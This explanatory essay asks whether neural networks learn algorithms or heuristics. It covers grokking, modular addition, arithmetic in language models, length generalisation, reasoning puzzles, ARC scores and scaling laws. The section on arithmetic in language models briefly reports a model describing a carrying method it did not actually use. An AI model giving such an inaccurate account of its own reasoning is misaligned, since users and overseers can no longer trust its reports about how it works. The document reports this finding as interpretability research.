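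The simplest function that fits the data may be the wrong one. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a rule that detects grass may be simpler than one that detects cows. The grass rule will work just as well on similar photographs but fail on one of a cow on a beach.

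## Whether training finds algorithms or collections of heuristics

A network that recognises cows by looking for grass has learned a heuristic, or shortcut, whereas one that had learned long addition would have an algorithm, a method that works for every pair of numbers. Either could fit its training data perfectly. Some researchers think training mostly finds algorithms and is in effect a search for short programs. This idea builds on a theory of prediction from the 1960s.

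### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to predict any sequence of symbols x. It considers every program p whose output begins with x, gives it a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), where ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, and adds up the weights:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The probability that the next symbol is s is then M(xs)/M(x), where xs is the sequence extended by s. (A correction deals with programs that print nothing more.)

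Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever, and the other is 15 bits long and prints only 1s from now on. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so the method gives a 97% probability that the next symbol is 0. If a 1 appears instead, the method discards the shorter program.

If a program of ℓ bits can compute a predictor, the total loss of Solomonoff's method exceeds that predictor's by at most 0.69ℓ, however long the sequence is and wherever it comes from. For a 1,000-bit program, the excess is at most 693, which is less than 0.001 per symbol over a million symbols.

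Nobody can run the method, because some programs run forever without printing another symbol, and no general procedure can identify them all. A time limit on each program solves that problem, but the method would still take far too long, just as the laptop that tries every possible program would.

In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train networks to imitate Solomonoff induction. They ran random programs with a time limit and trained networks to predict their output. To predict such data as well as possible, a network has to weigh the programs that could have produced it, much as Solomonoff's method does. Larger networks did better, and some of the skill carried over to sequences from other sources. But the researchers designed the data for this purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that training on photographs or ordinary text has the same effect.

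### The program-synthesis hypothesis

According to the program-synthesis hypothesis, deep learning works because gradient training finds the kind of solution that Solomonoff induction favours, using a practical amount of computation. A "program" here is a computation built from simple pieces that each use only a few inputs.

One objection to describing training as a search for programs is that the description is trivial. Every program computes a function, so any method that fits functions to data could be called a search for programs. Supporters reply that someone fitting a polynomial chooses the form of the answer in advance. Nobody tells a network which intermediate steps to use, so the claim that training finds compact ones is substantive. A more moderate view is that networks find fairly simple solutions but not the simplest, and that these solutions, like living things, have some tidy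 modules with many fragile connections between them.

A formal version of the hypothesis would have to define when two parameter settings run the same program. The definition must refer to the parameters as well as the functions they compute, because a lookup table and a formula can give the same answer to every possible input. But parameters vary continuously, so on a path from a setting that looks answers up to one that calculates them, it isn't obvious where the program changes.

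The mathematician Daniel Murfet (dmurfet, 2018) noted in *Spaces of programs and synthesis* that mathematics had no proper theory of "spaces" of programs. He quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who held that no meaningful measure of distance between programs could exist, because changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. Murfet thinks such a space is meaningful for neural networks, because training improves the computation by using its derivatives.

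The formal version would also have to explain why gradient descent finds short programs. One conjecture is that simple programs lie on easy paths to the more complex programs that contain them, like the lower steps of a staircase function. This can't be true of every short program, because gradient descent fails to learn hidden parity, which a short program can compute. The hypothesis needs to specify which programs training can find. So far, the evidence comes from examples.

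### Addition on a circle

The best-understood example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 60 + 70 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on part of a small table of this kind, mostly with a modulus of 97, and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had no information about which numbers were larger. In their main example, the operation was division and the network trained on half of the table. It answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but took nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half. They called this late generalisation grokking.

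Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It memorised them quickly and generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data. The trained network adds by rotation:

1. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, by storing the sine and cosine of that angle. It does this for five values of k, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
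2. It combines the two numbers with the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. This gives the position of a + b on each circle.
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), and adds up the scores for the five frequencies.

For k = 14, the number 60 is at 156° and 70 is at 242°. The cosines are −0.91 and −0.47, and the sines are 0.41 and −0.88. The first identity gives (−0.91)(−0.47) − (0.41)(−0.88) = 0.79, which is the cosine of 38°, and 17 is at 38° on this circle. No wrong answer is at exactly the same angle, but some come close, so the network needs several frequencies:

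| Frequency k | Score of 17 | Score of 25 | Score of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

At frequency 14, the answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. If all five frequencies count equally, no wrong answer gets a higher total than 33 does.

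Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the key frequencies from its output made the loss much worse, but removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. If the network uses this method, its last layer should need only ten directions in the network's internal activity, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

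Nanda and colleagues also found that the sudden improvement had a gradual cause. The network memorised the training sums in its first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000, it built the circle method while its accuracy on new sums hardly changed. It generalised only when it lost the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the new method. They attribute this to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step and so favours solutions that need less total weight. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar. Power and colleagues saw grokking without it, perhaps because they trained on small samples, whose noise also helps.

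The network has more than 200,000 parameters, enough to store the whole table of sums, so its size did not force it to find a rule. But it still stores a separate position for each of the 113 numbers. It can't add larger numbers or use a different modulus, and the "new" sums are the missing entries in a finite table.

### How typical is modular addition?

Power and colleagues also reported failures. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network in effect memorised the examples and never generalised in the training time allowed, even when given 95% of the table. This formula is about as short as the others they tried, so a short description was not enough for the network to generalise.

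Researchers often can't describe a network's method this exactly, even when the network generalises. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) explains that some other modular operations have no known formula to compare the network with. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other mathematical groups, such as the rearrangements of five cups, and proposed that networks use a generalised version of the rotation method. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied similar networks and concluded that they used a different method, based on sorting the rearrangements into families. Even for modular addition, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that modest changes to the architecture can lead to another method. An account that fits one network may therefore not fit another trained on the same task.

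Grokking is also not a reliable sign that a network has found an algorithm. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression, which can only fit a weighted sum. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports inducing it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminating it on tasks like modular addition. The paper attributes grokking to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. The evidence that Nanda and colleagues' network learned an algorithm comes from analysing its internal computations, and the delay before it generalised adds little to that evidence.

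In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues found structure in a larger network too, InceptionV1, which classifies photographs. They traced its connections and found a car detector that draws on detectors for windows and wheels. Other detectors in the network also share parts in this way. This is composition of the kind the hypothesis predicts, although "windows above wheels" is also a good example of a heuristic.

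### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from text that also covers many other subjects. In 2025 Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal units estimated the size of the sum, another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. Some of the same units were active when the model computed the year of a journal volume, so they weren't specific to prompts written as sums. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which it had not used.

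Also in 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found something closer to the circle method in three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines circles of several sizes with a straight line for overall magnitude. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotating these helices.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had examined two of those three models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, along with two versions of Llama 3, and reached a different conclusion. The researchers gave the models short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and located the units that mattered by replacing their activity with activity from a different arithmetic problem. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce the correct answers. Each responded to a simple pattern. One was active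 when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of every answer in that range.

Several weak rules can together single out one answer. If one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results ending in 8, the best candidates are 158, 168 and 178. A third rule that favours numbers with a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 leaves only 158. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection a "bag of heuristics", which they see as something between memorising the answers and following an algorithm.

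To test this explanation, they switched off all the units belonging to one kind of rule. Accuracy on the sums that rule applied to fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. Other rules still favoured the correct answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. They also examined saved copies of Pythia from different stages of training. The rules accumulated gradually, and there was no sign that they had replaced a different, earlier method. At every stage, switching off 25 relevant units per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

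The sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had more relevant units on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected models to make mistakes on sums that few rules covered. But those units gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Some units also failed to respond to inputs that fitted their pattern. For example, a unit that responds when the first number is even might respond to most even numbers but not to 226.

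The helix and the bag of heuristics could partly describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. A unit that reads a circle with a period of ten will seem to follow a rule about last digits, and one that reads the straight line will seem to follow a rule about size. Nikankin and colleagues accept that the models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. They sorted units into categories they had chosen by eye and counted a match when the overlap with a pattern exceeded 60%, so other categories might have produced a simpler description. The models they studied also store each number up to some limit as a single token, which makes the digit-by-digit method taught in school harder to learn.

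### Othello boards and planetary orbits

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They could still read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a flipped disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. It had apparently learned to track the board because this helps predict moves. A later analysis, which Nikankin and colleagues cite, found that it tracks the board using many separate heuristics.

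Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks use such knowledge when they learn something new. For Othello, they gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on a few examples. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board position should give them all the same label, even sequences that were not among the examples. It should also often give different labels to different boards. They repeated this with many random labellings and measured both tendencies, because a network that always answers 0 would pass the first test and fail the second.

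They found that the networks had only a weak tendency to generalise based on the state of the board. Instead, the networks tended to group positions by their legal next moves, which were all they had originally been trained to predict. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' findings, because a network can contain information about the board and use it to choose moves without relying on it when learning a new task. But general intelligence needs knowledge that carries over to new tasks, and networks that did better on this test also learned new tasks about the same world better.

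Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with planets. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were accurate even for systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. According to Newton, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formulas they recovered did not resemble Newton's, and differed from one set of solar systems to another.

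The test may require more than the training did. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed an ellipse around its sun. Johannes Kepler predicted such orbits accurately in the 17th century, before Newton explained them with a law of force. A compact program might therefore predict the positions using Kepler's laws, without calculating a force. But this doesn't explain why the network applied different laws to different samples, which suggests that it had no single account of the motion.

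*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 on up to 20 billion tokens. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain the failure, so the paper looks for an explanation in the network's inductive biases.

### The same picture from different networks

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argued in 2025 that a network can produce good outputs despite poor internal organisation. They compared small networks that draw a picture by taking each point's coordinates and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the variations they liked. The researchers trained the others with SGD to draw the same pictures.

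Changing a single weight in the evolved network for a picture of a skull could open or close the mouth without altering the rest of the face. Similar changes to the trained network mostly distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled, because it splits up what should be one concept, such as the symmetry of a face, and mixes the pieces with unrelated concepts. They suggest that large models may have the same problem, which could make it harder for them to learn new things or be creative.

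The comparison shows that gradient descent doesn't automatically find the tidiest network for a given function. But each trained network saw only one picture, and nothing in its task rewarded a mouth that could move separately. Training on millions of faces with different expressions would favor representing the mouth separately. Experiments on single pictures can't show whether large models do so consistently.

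### What should count as an algorithm

No result could disprove the hypothesis if "program" meant any computation built from simple parts, because even a lookup table would count. If "heuristic" meant any part that gives only partial support to an answer, Nanda and colleagues' network would also be a bag of heuristics, because each of its five frequencies supports the answer only weakly. But each frequency follows the same formula for all 12,769 sums, while many of the rules in Llama 3 miss some of the inputs they should cover.

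This suggests a stricter test. Someone who claims that a network uses an algorithm should describe the algorithm's steps and the inputs it covers, in much less space than a list of the answers would take. The description should predict which inputs the network will get wrong and what happens when researchers alter an intermediate result. The circle method passes most of this test. For a language model, a useful prediction would be that accuracy stays the same on number combinations that are rare in the training text, as long as the algorithm covers them.

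Failure to find an algorithm is weaker evidence. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor running old video games. They found patterns in its activity but could not work out how it processed information, even though it was running programs. Supporters of the program-synthesis hypothesis argue that researchers may be studying networks at a similarly unhelpful level. They may be right, but this argument could account for any negative result, so it isn't evidence for the hypothesis.

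The evidence on both sides depends on the choice of examples. Modular addition has a neat formula, and the network studied was small enough to analyse by hand. The arithmetic experiments made language models answer in a single pass, without writing down intermediate steps. A person who had to answer "226 − 68" instantly might also combine a rough estimate with a guess about the last digit.

A model that has learned only a bag of heuristics can still carry out an algorithm by using a chain of thought, just as a small table of memorised steps is enough to track the five cups. Adding long numbers column by column takes only 200 memorised cases, one for each pair of digits with or without a carried 1. Someone analysing a single pass through the model would find those cases but miss the algorithm, because it consists of a sequence of steps spread over many passes.

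## How far learned solutions extend beyond the training data

To add long numbers correctly from memorised cases, a model must find the right pair of digits at every step. A model trained on ten-digit sums may fail to do this on twenty-digit sums. Besides making problems longer, a test can go beyond the training data by combining familiar parts in new ways or by requiring a rule the data never contained.

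### Longer problems

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained small transformers from scratch and then tested them on longer examples than any in the training data:

| Task | Result on longer examples |
|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Near-perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Copying a string whose symbols all differ | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
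| Sorting | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copying a string of only two symbols | Failure |
| Addition and parity | No better than chance with five extra symbols |

The two copying tasks need different methods, although they look almost the same. To copy "a c d b", a model that has just written c can find c in the original and write whatever follows it. This works at any length as long as no symbol repeats. In "a b a a b", a can be followed by either a or b, so the model has to look back exactly the right number of places. Training on strings of 20 symbols doesn't train it to look back 45 places, as copying a longer string would require.

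Zhou and colleagues express this difference with RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. It has no loops, and a program can compare two positions or move by one place but can't do other arithmetic with positions. They conjecture that a transformer will probably handle longer inputs if a single short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on the training lengths. When all the training examples had the same length, counting didn't extend to longer inputs at all.

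Addition breaks the position rule, because the model has to match up digits that are far apart. Carrying is also difficult, because the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry that passes through every column, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. Zhou and colleagues therefore labelled each digit with a letter for its place and had the model write the answer backwards, so that 54 + 37 became "a5 b4 + a3 b7" and the answer "b1 a9". After training on sums of just over 40 digits, most of their models added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible carries. With the answer in the usual order, the labels helped only on sums with short carries, until the researchers added many examples with long carries to the training data.

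### Why some tasks extend

The conjecture now has a partial proof. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Xinting Huang, Andy Yang and colleagues, 2024) analyses an idealised learner that sees every input up to length n/2 and picks roughly the simplest transformer that fits them all. The proof uses C-RASP, a language whose programs can count how often something has occurred so far, compare counts and look a fixed distance back. If one C-RASP program solves the task at every length, then for large enough n the transformer the learner picks is also correct on all inputs up to length n. This is because only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be candidates. Each wrong one makes its first mistake at some length, and the learner rejects it once the training data include that length.

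This guarantee does not cover copying arbitrary strings. If the input is split in half, the second half can use only a fixed number of counts from far back in the first half. A count up to N takes about log₂ N bits, which is 10 bits for N = 1,000 and 20 bits for N = 1,000,000, but copying a random string of N bits requires all N of them. Any fixed number of counts is therefore too few for a long enough string. Adding n-digit numbers falls outside the guarantee for a similar reason.

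The theory predicted experimental results well. Xinting Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. They used 17 simple pattern-recognition tasks, found C-RASP programs for 13 of them, and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers succeeded on the 13 and failed on the rest. One of the failures was deciding whether the last letter other than e is a b, which a machine with two states can do.

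The guarantee doesn't say how large n has to be, and this led to an apparent counterexample. C-RASP can't decide whether a string has an even number of a's, but it can if no string has more than 50 of them. Transformers fail even at this limited task. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that a program for it has to list every acceptable count from 0, 2 and 4 up to 50. A program that checks for more than 50 a's needs only one number, which takes six binary digits. They prove, for two restricted versions of C-RASP, that the number of training examples needed grows at most exponentially with the length of the program. The threshold check therefore needs relatively few examples, while the parity task might need an astronomical number. This is only an upper limit, so it is consistent with the failure but doesn't prove that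 training has to fail.

### Longer chains of thought

A chain of thought lets transformers represent computations that a single pass probably can't, but training must also find a way of writing the chain that keeps working as it gets longer. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that with a fixed vocabulary and standard position codes, the C-RASP guarantee covers only problems in TC⁰, even with a chain of thought. The guarantee therefore probably doesn't cover tracking five cups.

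Copying is one obstacle. Another is finding the latest value of a variable that has changed several times, which *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) also identifies as impossible in C-RASP. Suppose a log reads "x = 1, x = 0, x = 1". Counting the values gives two 1s and one 0, but doesn't show which came last. If x began at 0 and the log records changes instead ("0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1"), counting is enough, because there is one more change to 1 than to 0, so x must now be 1.

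Kraus and colleagues combine this kind of log with unique labels for memory locations. With an unlimited supply of labels, the guarantee extends to everything a Turing machine can compute. Their small transformers, trained on sequences of up to 30 symbols, could track five cups at about 1.7 times that length with labels alone, and did better when they also recorded changes. Labels also generally helped three existing language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The earlier proof by Yu Huang and colleagues that training can find a method for long cup problems doesn't contradict the TC⁰ limit, because their set-up also uses labels whose number grows with the problem.

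Another remedy is to have the model repeat its layers more times for longer problems. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), this improved generalisation on copying, parity and addition.

So the failures depend heavily on the format of the problem. That is encouraging for engineers, but in most of these experiments the researchers designed the format around the right algorithm, which they already knew, and nobody can do that for a problem whose solution is unknown.

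### New combinations of familiar parts

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested recurrent networks on commands such as "walk twice" and "run and look", which the networks had to translate into sequences of actions. When they held back a random selection of commands for testing, the best network got more than 99% of them right. Then they held back every combination that contained "jump", so the network saw "jump" only on its own during training. It learned "walk twice" and "run twice", but got only about 1% of commands like "jump twice" right. The training data doesn't force a learner to treat "jump" like the other verbs, though people do so automatically.

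Language models overcame this particular failure within a few years. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave a model 14 examples of how to break a command into shorter ones and build up the answer. It got at least 99% right on every version of the test, including one with longer commands. With an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, it got only 16%. The model had already learned what "twice" means from a great deal of English text, and the researchers had shown it how to divide up the problem.

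*Faith and Fate* (Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on multiplication, which combines single-digit products, carries and additions. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on a very large number of multiplications. It was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. They concluded that transformers match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen before, instead of learning a general method.

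Reasoning models raised this limit by writing out the steps. In September 2024 Yuntian Deng reported that OpenAI's o1 could multiply numbers of up to nine digits with reasonable accuracy, while GPT-4o did poorly beyond four. Much stronger models have appeared since, so nine digits is a lower bound on what current models can do.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Such results did not settle whether reasoning models had learned general methods. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the models had not. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules, and a simulator that checked every move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

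The largest of n discs can't move until the other n − 1 are all on the spare peg. After it moves, those n − 1 have to move again, on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

Adding 1 to both sides shows that M(n) + 1 doubles with each disc. One disc takes one move, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model with and without long chains of thought, and also tested o3-mini. The versions without a long chain of thought did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, but every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero above a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with five discs and failed with eight. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to produce shorter chains of thought, although they had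 plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them the correct algorithm didn't improve their results.

A small error rate could cause a similar collapse. The table shows how long the answer is at about ten tokens per move, and the probability of a perfect answer if each move is right 99% of the time:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
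| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically 0 |

A constant error rate doesn't fully explain the results, however, because Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

**Output limits.** The estimate of ten tokens per move comes from a critical reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose first version mistakenly gave five. At ten tokens per move, a single list of moves exceeds 64,000 tokens only with 13 or more discs. The reply also considers a stricter reading of the task, in which the model has to repeat the whole list at every step of its reasoning and eight discs would take about 326,000 tokens. But the puzzle can be solved without this repetition, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the models mostly stopped well short of their limit. The reply's stronger point is that,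 in preliminary tests, several models could write a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, so they had the general method even if they couldn't reliably carry it out step by step.

**Impossible puzzles.** In River Crossing, pairs made up of a client and a bodyguard cross a river in a small boat, and no client may be near another client's bodyguard unless their own is present. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, point out that the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs if the boat has three seats. The Apple researchers had tested such cases and counted the results as failures.

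The number of pairs in a river-crossing puzzle is a poor measure of its difficulty. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably transported 100 pairs in a boat with four seats. The solution takes 197 crossings but repeats a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work.

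Impossible puzzles also don't explain why Claude 3.7 failed with three pairs and two seats, because that version can be solved in 11 moves. It has only 128 arrangements of people and boat, many of them unsafe, according to the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026). Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of River Crossing may be rare on the web. But familiarity with a puzzle can also mislead a model. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changes a known puzzle so that the boat can carry 300 kg and the people and supplies together weigh 290 kg. Claude 3.5 added up the weight correctly but still planned five crossings instead of one.

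To find out whether long answers caused the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time. It still struggled with about eight discs or more. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving discs back and forth without making progress. But in November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move.

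The collapse occurred in the models and set-ups that the Apple researchers tested, but it was not a fixed limit on systems built from language models. Meyerson and colleagues' system succeeded partly because people supplied the method and the error correction. Its success shows that such a system can carry out a supplied method reliably, but it doesn't show that a model can work out an unfamiliar rule.

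### Rules the model has not seen

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test this. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks the solver to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a simplified, invented example with a single row, in which each number stands for a colour and 0 is an empty square:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 3 0 0 3 0 | 0 3 3 3 3 0 |
| Example 2 | 5 0 0 5 0 0 | 5 5 5 5 0 0 |
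| Test | 2 0 2 0 4 0 0 4 | ? |

The rule "fill every gap between the first and last coloured squares" fits both examples, but the test row has two colours, so it's unclear which should fill the middle gap. The rule "join squares of the same colour" gives 2 2 2 0 4 4 4 4. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30, and the solver must get every square right.

ARC-AGI-2, which came out in 2025, uses harder rules, often several at once. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, where the player has to discover what the actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has published these scores:

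| Test | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | 30.16% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Costs have fallen too, at least on the original test, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task.

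A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and ARC Prize treats its score as the one to use for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the information it keeps in view during a game. Both September scores come from the same model on the same day, so the gap of 37 percentage points is not progress over time.

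One explanation for the gap is that Astra could work out most of the rules but, in long games, lost track of what it had learned. If so, the higher score is a fair measure of the whole system. But if the designers adapted the features to games like these, they deserve some of the credit. Testing the same features on unfamiliar tasks, and with other companies' models, would help decide between these explanations. In its announcement, OpenAI describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated, while ARC Prize stresses that it is not claiming Astra is AGI.

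The ARC scores come from hidden tasks, so models can't simply have memorised the answers, but they could have practised on similar tasks, since many are public and developers can generate more. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think had used ARC's standard colour names in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

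The scores also suggest that practice matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the original test but only 0.37% on the newer ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out. ARC-AGI-3 requires exploration and memory as well as finding rules, so the drop doesn't prove that the earlier skill was narrow. It does show that a high score on one kind of new rule is weak evidence of how a model will do on another. Scores from the day a format comes out are better evidence of how models handle unfamiliar rules than scores from six months later, when developers have had time to prepare.

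If the hidden tasks have new rules, practice can't be the whole explanation, because the model still has to infer each rule from a few examples or moves. Models may have learned how to solve ARC-like problems in general, which is more than memorising but less than being able to learn any new kind of task.

### Which predicted failures have lasted

Chollet predicted failures of all these kinds in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*. He argues that a trained network is a fixed curve fitted to data, that it fails on any sufficiently new problem, however simple, and that larger models have made no progress on this. He gives the example of a puzzle that no leading model could solve at the time. The recent ARC scores are hard to reconcile with such a strong claim.

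He might reply that the systems with these scores do more than apply a fixed curve, because they write long chains of thought and test ideas before answering. That would defend his claim about single passes, but not a prediction that systems built on deep learning would remain unable to handle new rules.

He also argues that transformers can't learn the exact method for addition, and says language models are about 70% accurate unless they run code. Experiments with numbers longer than those in training support him for small transformers that answer in a single pass and use an ordinary format. But Zhou and colleagues' models could add such numbers when the digits were labelled and the answer was written in reverse, so the architecture doesn't rule out a general method.

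The most persistent failures are those with a mathematical explanation, such as parity and copying repetitive strings at lengths beyond the training data. These are failures of standard transformers, and labels, loops or a well-designed chain of thought can overcome them. Models have also scored near zero at first on each new ARC format, but for less time with each one. On the original 2019 test, language models stayed near zero for years, and GPT-4o reached only about 5% in 2024. On ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, the near-zero scores lasted only months. It is still unclear whether models can adapt to a new format without another round of training.

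## Scaling and what trained systems now achieve

Developers often respond to failures like these by training another model with more parameters, data and computation. They can predict fairly well how much this will lower the pretraining loss, but not which failures it will remove.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They described the results with a formula:

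L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants didn't fit the data. They recovered 240 of the results from the colours of the dots in a graph and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting software had stopped too early, as one of their lead authors confirmed, and their paper had also rounded β too much. The table gives their unrounded constants and the corrected ones:

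| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these numbers the corrected formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974

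A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would need about 100 times the computation. Its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.037 + 0.032 = 1.886. The typical probability (geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and scaling could not raise it above 16.2%. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the larger model assigns a 1,000-token text a probability about 10³⁸ times higher than the smaller model does.

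The original constants predict 1.921 and 1.806 for the same two models. The second figure is slightly below the corrected E, so no model could reach it under the corrected formula, although E has a standard error of 0.03. For a budget the size of Chinchilla's, the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter under the original constants and about 20 under the corrected ones, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used.

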